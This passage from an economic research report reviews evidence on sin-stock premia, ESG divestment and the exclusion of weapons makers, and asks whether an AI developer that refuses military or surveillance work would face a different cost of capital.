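US tobacco companies faced enormous lawsuits until they settled with state governments in the late 1990s. If investors had expected a worse outcome, the shares would have been cheap before the settlement and done well afterwards, even if no one had required a higher return. Hong and Kacperczyk also suggest that when few investors own a company, each bears more of its legal risk and requires a higher return for it, as in Merton's model.

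American tobacco lawsuits do not seem to explain the whole premium. The estimate was 21 basis points a month both when tobacco was excluded and in a sample of 112 European and Canadian companies from eight countries, where tobacco companies faced far less litigation. This is somewhat below the main US figure, so unexpectedly good returns on tobacco shares may have accounted for some of the premium.

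Hong and Kacperczyk acknowledge that gambling companies, too, may have had unexpectedly good news, and that the result is rarely significant without both gambling and tobacco. Many US states legalised casinos between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and the number of listed gambling companies rose from 26 in 1987 to 68 in 1997. Gambling companies made up more than half of the sample from 1991 on, and each company counted equally in the time-series portfolio.

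The premium on alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares stayed at 30 basis points a month when the three days around each quarterly earnings announcement were excluded. Earnings surprises therefore don't explain the premium, although they partly explained the high returns on heavy carbon emitters. The test does not cover court rulings or new gambling laws, which come on other days.

If investors began to shun tobacco as its health risks became known, tobacco shares should have done badly during that shift and well afterwards. They did trail the market by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1965. However, the medical findings that made tobacco disreputable also threatened its future sales, so this underperformance does not show whether investors worried more about tobacco's reputation or its sales.

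Evidence from Europe supports both litigation risk and social norms as explanations for higher returns on sin stocks. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) reports that Salaber studied these stocks in 18 European countries from 1975 to 2006 and found higher returns where the risk of litigation was greater. Investors in Protestant countries also appeared to require a higher return on them than investors in Catholic countries.

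### Profitable companies that invest little

Sin companies tend to be profitable and to spend relatively little on expansion. Shares in companies with these traits have earned high returns in other industries too, and in 2015 Fama and French added both traits to their standard model of share returns. Blitz and Fabozzi used the new model to test whether sin shares still earned higher returns than it predicted.

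Blitz and Fabozzi's main US sample covers alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies from 1963 to 2016, weighted by market value. Adjusted only for market risk, these shares earned an extra 47 basis points a month, or 5.6% a year. Blitz and Fabozzi then adjusted for two more factors: the difference in return between profitable and unprofitable companies, and between companies that invest little and those that invest a lot. The extra return shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

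They found the same for a global sample of developed markets from 1990 to 2016, which also included gambling. In Europe, the remaining return was slightly negative, and in Japan there was no significant premium to explain. No single sin industry had a significant premium left in any market. Even with a sin factor added, the older model could not explain the high returns on profitable companies in general.

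A separate study by Richey reached almost the same result. Swedroe reports in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* that the extra return on US vice stocks was 2.5–2.9% a year under the older models and 0.1% under the new one.

These tests cast doubt on the idea that investors require higher returns from sin companies because of what they sell. They do not explain why profitable companies with low investment earned high returns. If investors required those returns, a cigarette maker had a high cost of capital, but so did a food company with the same profitability and investment. If returns instead kept exceeding what investors expected, neither company had a high cost of capital.

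The evidence does not rule out some effect of exclusion. The estimated premium is not significantly different from zero, but a true premium of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would be almost impossible to detect in data this noisy. Blitz and Fabozzi also compared sin stocks with the whole market rather than with similar consumer industries. Their result concerns returns, so it does not explain why Hong and Kacperczyk found lower share prices even after adjusting for profitability. Still, exclusion now seems unlikely to create a premium of 2.5–3.5% a year.

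### Boycott risk

The main counterargument comes from Luo and Balvers (2017), *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*. In their model, the investors left holding sin stocks want extra return for any share that tends to move with those stocks. A company with a clean reputation can therefore pay the premium too, for example if it uses the same raw materials as a shunned company.

Luo and Balvers measured this risk with a portfolio of alcohol, coal and tobacco shares, after removing its correlation with the rest of the market. They then tested whether industries whose shares moved more closely with the portfolio had higher average returns. From 1999 to 2012, each unit of exposure was associated with an extra return of 1.33% a month, or about 16% a year. In data going back to 1963, the extra return was about 40% as large. They attribute the difference to fewer investors using social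 screens before the late 1990s.

Luo and Balvers also tested other explanations for the boycott premium. Industries with more legal settlements had higher returns, as did those with fewer stock analysts relative to their size. Both effects disappeared once they included exposure to the boycott portfolio, while the boycott premium remained. A measure of how hard shares were to trade did not explain the premium either. These results count against the idea that the premium merely compensates investors for lawsuits, obscurity or illiquidity, at least as far as these measures capture them.

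But the study does not control for profitability and investment, the two factors that removed the premium in Blitz and Fabozzi's tests. The estimates are also too large to be plausible as required returns. Tobacco's exposure was 1.20, which implies an extra return of about 19% a year. Luck is a more likely explanation for much of the extra return. The average coal company's market value, for instance, was six times as high in 2003–2012 as in the previous decade.

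The evidence for the model's other predictions was weaker. Among companies with no connection to sin, those most exposed to the boycott portfolio returned about 5% a year more than the least exposed, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The boycott premium had a correlation of 0.36 with the proportion of mutual fund money in funds that held none of the boycotted shares. That proportion averaged 45%, but in Luo and Balvers's own figures screens never covered more than about 11% of professionally managed money, so many of the funds they counted as boycotting must have had other reasons for not owning the few dozen boycotted companies.

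*When Tastes Affect Asset Prices* (2026), a theoretical paper, challenges the inference that shares earn a premium because they move together. Investors' tastes can push a whole group of shares up and down together, but this risk earns no extra return if ordinary investors can hedge it and still hold the business risks they want. In Luo and Balvers's model, ordinary investors cannot all do both, because together they have to own every share the others refuse. A correlation among sin stocks does not settle this disagreement, which is about how well the remaining investors can get rid of the risk.

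In *A Sustainable Capital Asset Pricing Model (S-CAPM)*, Zerbib (2022) applied his combined model of exclusion and tastes to US sin stocks from 1999 to 2019 and estimated an average exclusion effect of 2.79% a year. The estimate was 2.5% for 2000–2018 in a 2019 draft and 1.43% in another of his drafts. Differences in the period covered may explain part of the gap, but an estimate that nearly doubles between versions of one paper depends heavily on the details of the model. The results are better evidence that the effect is positive than of its size.

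### What carries over to an AI company

An AI developer that refuses weapons or surveillance work resembles the food and soft drink companies in these studies more than the cigarette makers. The sin premium is at most an estimate of the extra return investors might require if the developer accepted work that many of them shun. The studies do not test whether investors require a higher return from a food company because it has decided not to sell cigarettes, so they do not show whether refusing such work raises an AI developer's cost of capital.

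The sin-stock premium is probably too high even as an estimate of how much accepting military contracts would raise an AI developer's cost of capital. Most sin companies earn much of their income from the product that investors object to, whereas military contracts might be a small part of an AI developer's sales. Hong and Kacperczyk left weapons makers out of their main sample because it was unclear whether many Americans consider defence a sin, but including them changed the results little. And if sin stocks did well because the companies were profitable and invested little, their returns are a poor guide to a developer that spends heavily on chips and data centres.

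The sin stock evidence would apply more directly if investors shunned an AI developer for turning down a contract. But mutual funds and hedge funds held sin stocks almost as readily as other stocks, and they would have even less reason to avoid the developer.

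## Evidence from ESG exclusion screens and divestment campaigns

Investors have avoided tobacco and gambling for so long that researchers can seldom compare a company's share price before and after the avoidance began. Researchers can make this comparison for divestment campaigns, in which investors sell their holdings in a company or sector on ethical or political grounds, because the campaigns have dates. They can also make it when an index adds or removes a company based on its ESG record. Studies that use these dates mostly find small effects, while studies that compare companies with good and bad records often find much larger ones.

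### The South African boycott

In the 1970s and 1980s, American universities, churches and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, in protest against apartheid. Many companies left the country, and in 1986 Congress imposed economic sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how prices reacted when legislators or shareholders increased the pressure and when companies announced that they would leave. They found little effect on the share prices of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

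Their explanation is that the companies had very little business in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profits there and recovers half the value of that business when it sells, its shares should fall by about 0.5%, less than a typical share moves in a day.

This explains why shareholders lost so little when companies left South Africa, but not why they also lost so little when companies stayed. A pension fund that barred South African business sold its whole holding in a company, even if the company's operations there were small. The lack of a price effect suggests that other investors readily bought the shares, or that the funds that sold were too small to move the price. Shareholders may also have expected any penalty to be brief, because a company with so little at stake could end it cheaply by leaving.

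The withdrawals resemble a use restriction because the companies gave up lawful income that some of their shareholders objected to. Teoh and colleagues found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it withdrew. That fits the two-group model of exclusion, in which other investors sell newly acceptable shares to the excluders at almost the same price.

### Companies that joined or left a social index

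Berk and van Binsbergen, whose formula put the effect of exclusion at 0.44 basis points, also looked for it in the prices of companies whose ESG status changed. They used quarterly returns on US shares and the membership of the FTSE4Good US index from 2002 to 2021. In simplified form, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated

quarterly return = c + γ × member + δ × change

Here "member" is 1 while a company belongs to the index and 0 otherwise. "Change" is 1 in the quarter when it joins, −1 in the quarter when it leaves and 0 otherwise. The full version has matching terms for the broader FTSE index of US shares, to control for the effect of entering that index. If exclusion raises the required return, members should earn slightly less on average (a negative γ), and a share's price should jump when it joins (a positive δ).

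Joining raised the price by 24 basis points, or 0.24%, which was not significantly different from zero. To convert this into a change in required return, Berk and van Binsbergen divide by the share's duration, the percentage by which its price falls when the required return rises by one percentage point. The example company, with a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, has a duration of about 20, so its required return would fall by about 1.2 basis points. The estimate of γ was also close to zero, but too imprecise to support a conclusion.

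A test like this can rule out a large penalty but cannot distinguish a tiny one from a small one. Suppose it covered 500 entries and exits, and unrelated factors gave each share's quarterly return a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average price change would then have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the test could reliably detect only price changes of at least about 1.3%, equivalent to 7 basis points of required return. A penalty of 5 basis points could easily go unnoticed, but one of 50 basis points would lower the example company's price by 9%, which would be hard to miss.

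Index membership also moves little money. The largest fund that tracks FTSE4Good US held $12 billion in a stock market worth about $50 trillion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. That is 0.024% of the market. All ESG index funds together held just over $200 billion, or 0.4%, and many of them follow other indexes. If buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 1%, as the studies cited by Cheng and colleagues suggest, joining the index should raise the price by between 0.02% and 0.4%. The estimate of 0.24% falls within that range, so it is compatible with the less elastic demand that critics of the formula propose. It cannot show what would happen if investors holding a tenth of all wealth sold.

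Other institutions do seem to trade on such changes. Barontini and Gioja (2025) found in *The market power of ESG index providers* that both long-term and short-term institutional investors bought shares in companies added to ESG indexes and sold shares in companies removed from them. Strategic investors, who typically hold shares for control, reduced their stakes before a removal and increased them afterwards, so the removed companies still had willing buyers.

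### How much money investors screen

The formula's result depends heavily on how much wealth belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk cited an estimate of 0.35 basis points from an early version of the paper. The estimate rose to 8 basis points when he and van Binsbergen replaced their own figure for ESG investors' share of US stock market wealth, 2%, with one from US SIF, a trade group for sustainable investing.

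Berk said the trade group almost certainly overestimated the number. In 2022, US SIF tightened its own definition by no longer counting managers who claimed to consider ESG across all their assets without naming any criteria, and its total fell from $17.1 trillion to $8.4 trillion. Its 2024 count was $6.5 trillion, or 12% of professionally managed money in the United States. With 12%, the formula gives about 3 basis points.

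Many investors with ESG policies would still buy any share at the right price. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2023), in *Green Tilts*, compared what US institutions owned with what they would have owned without regard to ESG. Institutions that mentioned ESG criteria in their policies held $35 trillion, but they usually reduced their holdings in polluting companies without selling them entirely. The largest institutions leaned increasingly towards green shares, while smaller institutions and households leaned the other way.

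Berk and van Binsbergen's 2% may be too high as a measure of true exclusion. Yang and Yasuda (2026) used machine learning to sort US sustainable mutual funds by the aims in their prospectuses. In 2023, the 1,523 funds held $1.7 trillion. Funds with 88% of this money used ESG information to seek better financial results and favoured companies with high ESG scores. Funds with another 10% had moral aims and relied on exclusion screens. They held about $170 billion, or a third of 1% of the stock market, and the formula implies that excluding this share changes the cost of capital by less than a tenth of a basis point. Pension funds, churches and endowments that exclude shares directly would add to the total.

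Investors withdrew a net $8.6 billion from sustainable funds worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, only about 0.2% of the money in these funds, according to Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows* reports (2025). European funds had their first quarterly outflow in Morningstar's records. Americans had been withdrawing money since late 2022, while some US states passed laws against ESG investing. Worldwide withdrawals reached $55 billion in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because one British pension client moved its money into custom ESG accounts.

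Exclusion may outlast the popularity of ESG, since Yang and Yasuda found that performance had little effect on whether investors in the moral funds added or withdrew money. But there were never enough of these investors to change the required return much.

### Norway's exclusions and the fossil-fuel campaign

Norway's sovereign wealth fund provides a sharper test because it is a single investor that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It published its ethical exclusions with reasons until parliament suspended new ones in 2025. In *The Impact of Sovereign Wealth Funds on Global Financial Markets*, Beck and Fidora (2008) ran an event study of the fund's early exclusions and found no significant effect on share prices.

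If selling 1% of a company lowers its share price by 1%, the fund's exit should lower the price by about 1.5%, raising the example company's required return by 8 basis points. With only a few dozen exclusions, an event study could miss an effect that small. A study of only the announcement day would certainly miss much of it, because the fund normally sells its shares before it announces an exclusion. Such a study mainly measures whether the news makes other investors think worse of the company or sell as the fund did.

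Hoepner and Schopohl (2018), in *On the Price of Morals in Markets*, studied the longer-run returns of companies that the Norwegian fund and Sweden's national pension funds had excluded. After adjustment for risk, portfolios of these companies earned about the same as the funds' benchmark indexes. If exclusion lastingly raises the return that investors require, the excluded shares should eventually earn more. As with sin stocks, though, returns are too noisy to reveal a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

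The campaign against fossil fuels, which spread from American colleges after 2011, produced more evidence of price falls. Dordi and Weber (2019), in *The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price of Fossil Fuel Stocks*, studied the 200 listed companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves. Around prominent divestment announcements, these companies' shares fell by more than overall market movements would predict. The divesting investors often held too few shares for their own sales to explain the falls. More plausibly, the announcements led other investors to expect stricter climate policy and therefore lower profits. Oil prices also collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and adjusting for overall market movements would not fully remove the effect of that collapse on oil shares.

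The divestment movement seems to have had more influence on new fundraising. In *Does the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement Impact New Oil and Gas Fundraising?*, Cojoianu and colleagues (2021) used data from 33 countries between 2000 and 2015 and found that oil and gas companies raised less new capital in countries where the investors who had pledged to divest had more money. The study measures the amount of capital rather than its cost, and companies may have raised less partly because they wanted less.

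Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that decided to stop financing coal. Coal companies whose lenders adopted strict policies borrowed less than other coal companies and were more likely to close power plants. A coal company depends on a limited number of banks that know its business and can lend large sums, so a replacement may be hard to find. The finding is a problem for Berk and van Binsbergen's argument that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because other investors will step in. Their argument describes the stock market well, since anyone can buy the shares. An AI developer that raises billions from a few private investors is in some respects closer to the coal company.

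### Studies that find larger effects

The best-known evidence that investors charge companies more for capital when they have a bad environmental record is *Environmental Externalities and Cost of Capital* (Chava, 2012; journal version 2014). Chava used ratings by KLD, a firm that recorded problems such as hazardous waste and heavy emissions at large US companies. For shares, he estimated the implied cost of capital from analysts' forecasts, with 13,114 observations. For debt, he measured the spread, which is the interest and fees a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, on 5,879 bank loans made between 1992 and 2007.

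Chava controlled for size, debt and other traits. He also ran each test with and without a control for industry, which limits the comparison to similar businesses. The table shows how much each problem added. Asterisks mark results that were not significant at the 5% level.

| Environmental problem | Required return on shares | Same, within industries | Loan spread | Same, within industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
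| Hazardous waste | +0.27 points | +0.23 points | +12% | +13% |
| Substantial emissions | +0.29 points | +0.18 points* | +9%* | +12% |
| Climate change | +0.69 points | +0.48 points | +15% | +3%* |

Companies with hazardous waste paid about 16 basis points more on their loans. *How Does a Firm's Environmental Profile Impact Its Cost of Equity* (Chava 2018), a summary for managers, describes this as a 12–13% increase in what lenders charge, but the percentage applies to the spread, which averaged 125 basis points, not the full interest rate. Companies with climate problems paid no detectable penalty compared with others in the same industry.

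The effects on shares are large. A required return 48 basis points higher would lower the example company's share price by about 9%. Chava suggests that exclusion by investors may be responsible, and the ownership data offer some support. Institutional ownership was 3.9 percentage points lower in companies with climate problems than in others in the same industry. If selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by 1%, this difference in ownership would account for about 20 of the 48 basis points.

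Regulation could explain the rest. If investors allow for a possible climate law but analysts leave it out of their forecasts, the implied cost of capital is too high, as in the earlier retaliation example. A one-in-five chance of a law that cut a coal-burning company's profits by 44% would account for all 48 basis points. Chava found that environmental problems did not predict bankruptcy, which makes default an unlikely explanation for the loan results. But a company can lose much of its profit to regulation without going bankrupt, and he acknowledged that he could not conclusively rule out risk as an explanation. In his summary for managers, he attributes the higher return on shares to future regulation, compliance costs and lawsuits.

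Fard, Javadi and Kim (2019) found a similar pattern in bank loans from 27 countries between 1990 and 2014. Banks charged more to companies that faced stricter environmental regulation, especially if the companies were short of money or in industries with a high risk of environmental lawsuits. They attribute this to banks' concern for the environment, but a bank that cared only about being repaid would probably charge these borrowers more too.

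US companies exposed to environmental problems also paid up to 64 basis points more for debt, according to Responsible Investor's *Former ABP research head wins Moskowitz Prize with paper showing bond costs*. Part of that difference may only compensate bond investors for expected defaults.

El Ghoul, Guedhami and colleagues (2011), in *Does corporate social responsibility affect the cost of capital?*, found that companies with better social ratings had a lower cost of equity. They used KLD's ratings of 2,809 US companies from 1992 to 2007 and several measures of the implied cost of capital. Good employee relations, environmental policies and product strategies contributed most, and companies in tobacco and nuclear power had a higher cost of equity. The link may not be causal, because well-run companies may both treat their staff well and be safer investments, and controls for factors such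 as size and industry cannot remove every such difference.

The highest figure comes from a 2019 study, *The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium*. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) reported its finding that a company one standard deviation lower on ESG characteristics had an expected return 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6% a year. That is more than 300 times the formula's baseline, which is hard to reconcile with how little money investors screen. Like the returns on sin stocks, it may also reflect luck or omitted risk.

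Close shareholder votes allow a better comparison, because companies where a proposal narrowly passed should be much like those where it narrowly failed. *ESG Cost of Capital* makes this comparison for environmental and social proposals. Passing one lowered the company's own loan costs, while its competitors paid 38 basis points more than the competitors of companies where the proposal failed (the average spread was 192 basis points). If lenders judge companies against one another, part of the gap between responsible and irresponsible borrowers comes from charging the irresponsible ones more, so the gap overstates how much a responsible company saves.

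For an AI developer that refuses some uses, the results on good conduct matter more than those on pollution. Chava found no meaningful relation between a company's environmental strengths and the return shareholders require. Lenders charged spreads about 15–20% lower to companies whose products benefited the environment, but better prospects for those products might explain the difference. A company that only avoids a harmful line of business should expect an even smaller discount.

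### The cost of capital managers believe they face

Companies make investment decisions using their own estimate of their cost of capital, which may differ from what investors require. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2023), in *Climate Capitalists*, collected these estimates from managers' remarks on conference calls. Before 2016, green and polluting companies gave similar figures. Since then, green companies' estimates have been about 1 percentage point lower on average than those of polluting companies. Some large energy and utility companies also began to apply a lower rate to their greener divisions than to the rest of the business.

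One percentage point is over 200 times the formula's baseline and twice Chava's within-industry estimate for climate problems. Exclusion alone probably does not lead investors to require a difference that large. Managers may have taken the popularity of green shares to mean that capital was cheap, or added a margin for the risk of climate regulation. The rate they choose still affects what their companies build. If an AI company's managers wrongly believed that investors penalised its use restrictions, they could therefore invest too little or drop the restrictions, even though its actual cost of capital had not changed.

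### How companies respond to more expensive finance

Advocates of divestment hope that a higher cost of capital will make a company change its behavior. Hartzmark and Shue (2023) tested this in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* by measuring how US companies' emissions changed after their financing became cheaper or more expensive. The most polluting companies emitted more relative to their sales when financing became more expensive, and less when it became cheaper. The greenest companies, many of them in services such as insurance, hardly changed either way because they had few emissions to cut.

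Hartzmark and Shue argue that a company short of money favours whatever brings in cash quickly. For a polluter, that usually means running old plants harder instead of investing in cleaner ones. They inferred changes in financing costs partly from share returns, which also reflect news about profits, so weak demand for a polluter's products might account for some of the result. Still, they found that higher financing costs went with more pollution, the opposite of what divestment campaigns intend.

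Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Good by Doing Nothing?*, found something similar when pressure from shareholders eased. They studied the creation of 55 share indexes in 30 countries, which gave the included companies more index-tracking shareholders. These companies' share prices then reacted less to earnings announcements. The companies also invested more, patented more green technology and emitted less carbon, especially the heavy emitters. Managers who worried less about the next quarter's profit apparently spent more on projects that take years to pay off.

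If an AI developer behaves the same way, expensive capital would make it more likely to loosen its use restrictions, even if no investor objected to them. A military contract brings in money soon, while the benefits of refusing it, such as a better reputation, take longer. However, the evidence comes from factories and power plants, and a developer with plenty of willing investors needs quick cash less.

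Whether exclusion changes conduct also depends on what a company must do to end it. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) argues that the threat to sell works only if selling can significantly move the share price. The paper cites a theory by Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier in which excluding a whole industry is often less effective than holding the companies in it that improve. An oil company cannot escape an exclusion of all oil companies by polluting less, but an AI developer excluded for refusing military work could win investors back by changing one line of its usage policy. Even a small penalty would therefore give the developer some reason to change it, just as companies with little business to lose in South Africa had reason to leave.

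## Exclusion of weapons makers and its partial reversal since 2022

An AI developer that refuses weapons work might hope to attract investors who shun arms makers. The benefit depends on how many investors exclude arms makers, how strictly and for how long. Such exclusions were common in Europe before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but many investors have relaxed them since.

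### Controversial weapons and ordinary arms

Some investors exclude only makers of controversial weapons. These are mostly weapons that treaties ban, such as cluster bombs, landmines and chemical weapons, though investors disagree about whether to include nuclear weapons. Other investors exclude all defence companies, including those that make tanks or fighter jets for their own country's armed forces.

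The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand barred 43 companies from all its products over controversial weapons, according to its *Sustainable Investment Review Q3 2024* (2024). It excluded a broader list of 63 weapons companies only from selected funds, so its other funds could still own an ordinary arms maker.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund can invest in arms makers, but it excludes those that make nuclear weapons or parts for them, including Boeing, Airbus, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. It also excludes companies for their conduct. The oil company Equinor copies many of the fund's decisions, and its exclusion list includes Bharat Electronics of India for selling weapons to states that used them in breach of the laws of war. Storebrand avoids every company that the fund excludes. A company that the fund excludes therefore loses other shareholders too.

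A company can often satisfy a narrow screen by giving up only a little business. Storebrand put the German arms maker Rheinmetall under observation in late 2023, after Rheinmetall bought a company that made phosphorus weapons. Rheinmetall stopped making and delivering these weapons by July 2024, and Storebrand took it off the observation list, though Rheinmetall could still make ordinary arms. Rheinmetall said its own policy already ruled out phosphorus weapons, so it might have stopped anyway. By the same logic, an AI developer that wants to satisfy investors with narrow screens needs to refuse only work on controversial weapons, and would gain nothing more from those investors by refusing all military work.

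EU law did not require banks to exclude defence companies. Some did so voluntarily, partly to protect their reputations, according to the European Banking Federation's *The Role of Banks in Financing the EU Defence Industrial Base* (2025). Matelly (2026), director of the Jacques Delors Institute, also attributes European exclusions as much to worries about reputation as to simplified ethical arguments. An investor who avoids arms makers for fear of bad publicity has little reason to continue once the public wants more weapons.

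### What the screens cost defence companies

For large listed companies, the models suggest a small cost. Suppose defence companies make up 2% of the stock market, have 1.5 times its variance and have a correlation of 0.6 with other shares. If investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to hold them, the two-group formula gives an extra required return of

6% × 1.5 × 0.02 × (0.2/0.8) × (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.029%

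or about 3 basis points. If 90% of the remaining investors are passive, the figure rises to 29 basis points. These inputs are only illustrative, and a fifth of all wealth is probably too high, since sustainable funds of every kind held 6.8% of the money in funds worldwide.

Small private companies are more exposed because they depend on a few banks and venture capital funds. The research firm CSIL surveyed and interviewed them for the European Commission. Its *Access to equity financing for European defence SMEs and midcaps* found that 40% of small and medium-sized defence companies had difficulty getting finance. CSIL's *Financing Challenges and Opportunities for European Defence SMEs* (2024) reports that in 2021–2022, 68% did not try to raise equity and 44% did not seek bank loans. Among all small and medium-sized EU companies, an average of 6.6% did not seek loans. CSIL estimated that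 the defence companies were short of about €2 billion in equity and €1–2 billion in loans.

These figures measure a shortfall in funding, not the cost of capital, and investor screens were only one of several causes. Agence Europe's *European Commission and European Investment Fund launch Defence Equity Facility* lists the others that investors gave: slow government procurement, costly regulation, checks on foreign investment and a shortage of investors willing to buy into older start-ups. The study also attributes the shortfall partly to banks and funds interpreting ESG criteria too strictly, but its estimate does not separate this effect from the others. Some companies may not have sought funding because they had too few orders to justify expanding.

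Comparisons with the United States have the same problem. Between January 2022 and July 2023, American venture capital and private equity firms made 80 investments in aerospace, defence and security, worth over €2.2 billion (Euronews, 2025). The EU had nine such deals, worth €32.7 million. American companies raised nearly 70 times as much, but they also had a far larger military customer and a far larger venture capital industry. Private equity is rare in most of the EU, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

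A gap in share valuations would be just as ambiguous. Suppose that before 2022 a European arms maker was worth 16 times its yearly cash flow and an American one 20 times. Under the constant-growth formula, required return minus growth would be 6.25% for the European company and 5% for the American one. Screens could account for at most 0.29 percentage points of that 1.25-point difference, even in the high case above, and slower expected growth could easily account for the rest. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the EU's shortfall in defence spending since the Cold War at €500 billion, according to CEPA.

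RUSI, a British defence think tank, made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of screens from other causes. After more than 100 Labour MPs signed a letter about the possible harm of ESG standards to defence companies' access to finance, RUSI's *Are ESG Standards the Scapegoat for Stalling Defence Growth?* compared the standards with other explanations. UKSIF's *ESG Not To Blame For Underinvestment in Defence Industry* quotes what appears to be the same paper as concluding that ESG rules and many investors' own ESG policies have "little impact on the defence industry's access to capital", and that the larger obstacles are procurement politics, long demand cycles and small companies' difficulty in meeting international banking standards. UKSIF represents sustainable investors and has an interest in this conclusion, just as arms makers have an interest in the opposite one. But the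 conclusion agrees with the models, at least for companies large enough to have listed shares.

### How investors loosened their rules

After the invasion, European governments ordered more weapons, and arms makers' share prices soared. Rheinmetall's shares rose from about €100 just before the invasion to more than €1,000 by March 2025, mainly because investors expected far more orders. Cheaper capital can explain very little of this rise. If the example company had been paying a penalty of 29 basis points and the penalty vanished, its share price would rise by about 6%.

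Investors who excluded arms makers missed the profits from this rise, but those missed profits probably did not prompt the first reversals. The Swedish bank SEB let some of its funds buy defence shares again from April 2022, about a year after barring them and before most of Rheinmetall's rise. The war had changed what many Europeans thought of arms makers. By 2025, many European banks were revising their exclusion policies in response to what the EBF calls the "shifting geopolitical landscape".

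Other banks kept their exclusion lists but found ways around them. Some bankers told the NATO Innovation Fund (NIF, 2025) that they financed an arms maker's non-weapons projects separately because this was quicker than changing bank policy. This works for a large manufacturer with many projects, but not for a start-up whose single technology has both civilian and military uses. An AI developer that sells one general-purpose model to all its customers has the same problem, because a lender cannot easily finance the model without also financing its military uses.

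Public institutions changed their rules too. In May 2024, the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, opened its lending to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It widened its rules again in March 2025 but still excluded weapons and ammunition. In June 2025, the European Commission published guidance on how its sustainable finance rules apply to defence. The rules treat defence like any other sector, according to a report by Eurosif, a European association for sustainable investment. The pensions magazine IPE reported that Eurosif found investors' approaches still ranged from refusing all defence companies on principle to judging each one by its risks and returns.

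Despite the change, small defence companies still face considerable financial barriers, according to the European Parliament's 2026 study *Advancing the inclusion of SMEs in the European Defence Technological and Industrial Base*. These barriers may persist because slow procurement and scarce venture capital matter more than the exclusions, although the exclusions that remain may also contribute.

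### Norway's suspension of ethical exclusions

Norway's sovereign wealth fund went further than most investors, mainly because of large technology companies. An independent Council on Ethics used to recommend exclusions, and Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, made the final decision. In 2024, the council worked on more than 250 companies and recommended excluding 15.

In the summer of 2025, under public pressure over the war in Gaza, the fund sold half of its Israeli holdings. It also sold its shares in Caterpillar, a US company whose bulldozers had been used in the Palestinian territories, and the US government publicly expressed concern. The council then planned to examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. A United Nations rapporteur had reported that the three gave Israel access to cloud and AI technology that improved its surveillance and military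 decision-making.

The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the council's work could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. The seven biggest US technology companies made up more than 15% of its stock holdings, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). On 4 November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Labour government needed votes from conservative opposition parties because its usual left-wing allies opposed the change.

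Three days later, the government introduced temporary guidelines that left earlier exclusions in place. The council still monitors companies but may not recommend new exclusions, and Norges Bank may not make any on ethical grounds. The bank can talk to companies, vote at their meetings and sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025).

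Size mattered so much because leaving out a large company can lower the fund's return far more than leaving out a small one. The seven technology companies each made up a little over 2% of the fund's shares on average. If one of them does 25 percentage points better than the rest of the market in a year, a fund that has left it out earns about 0.5 points less. Leaving out a company that makes up 0.02% of the portfolio and does equally well lowers the return by 0.005 points. Norway's fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget, so politicians notice the larger shortfall. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, complained that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want."

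In the exclusion models, being excluded raises a larger company's cost of capital more, but Norway's decision suggests that investors become less willing to exclude a company as it grows. The largest AI developers may therefore face little risk of exclusion for military work. If so, a rival that refuses such work gains no cost-of-capital advantage from avoiding exclusion.

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, proposed permanent rules on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), summarises the main changes. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend action. The fund could also invest in nuclear-weapons makers based in nuclear-armed states that are allied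 with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which means the United States, Britain and France. According to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026), the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones.

Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, had called it a paradox that Norway relied on NATO's nuclear weapons but could not invest in the companies that made them. Norway had also just agreed to buy £10 billion of warships from BAE Systems, which the fund excluded. But the Greens, the Socialist Left and some members of his own Labour Party attacked the nuclear proposal (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The government will consult the public before making its own proposal. Stoltenberg has told LO, Norway's largest trade union federation, to expect new rules from 2027, so the temporary ones still apply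 (LO, 2026).

### Technology companies excluded over military and surveillance work

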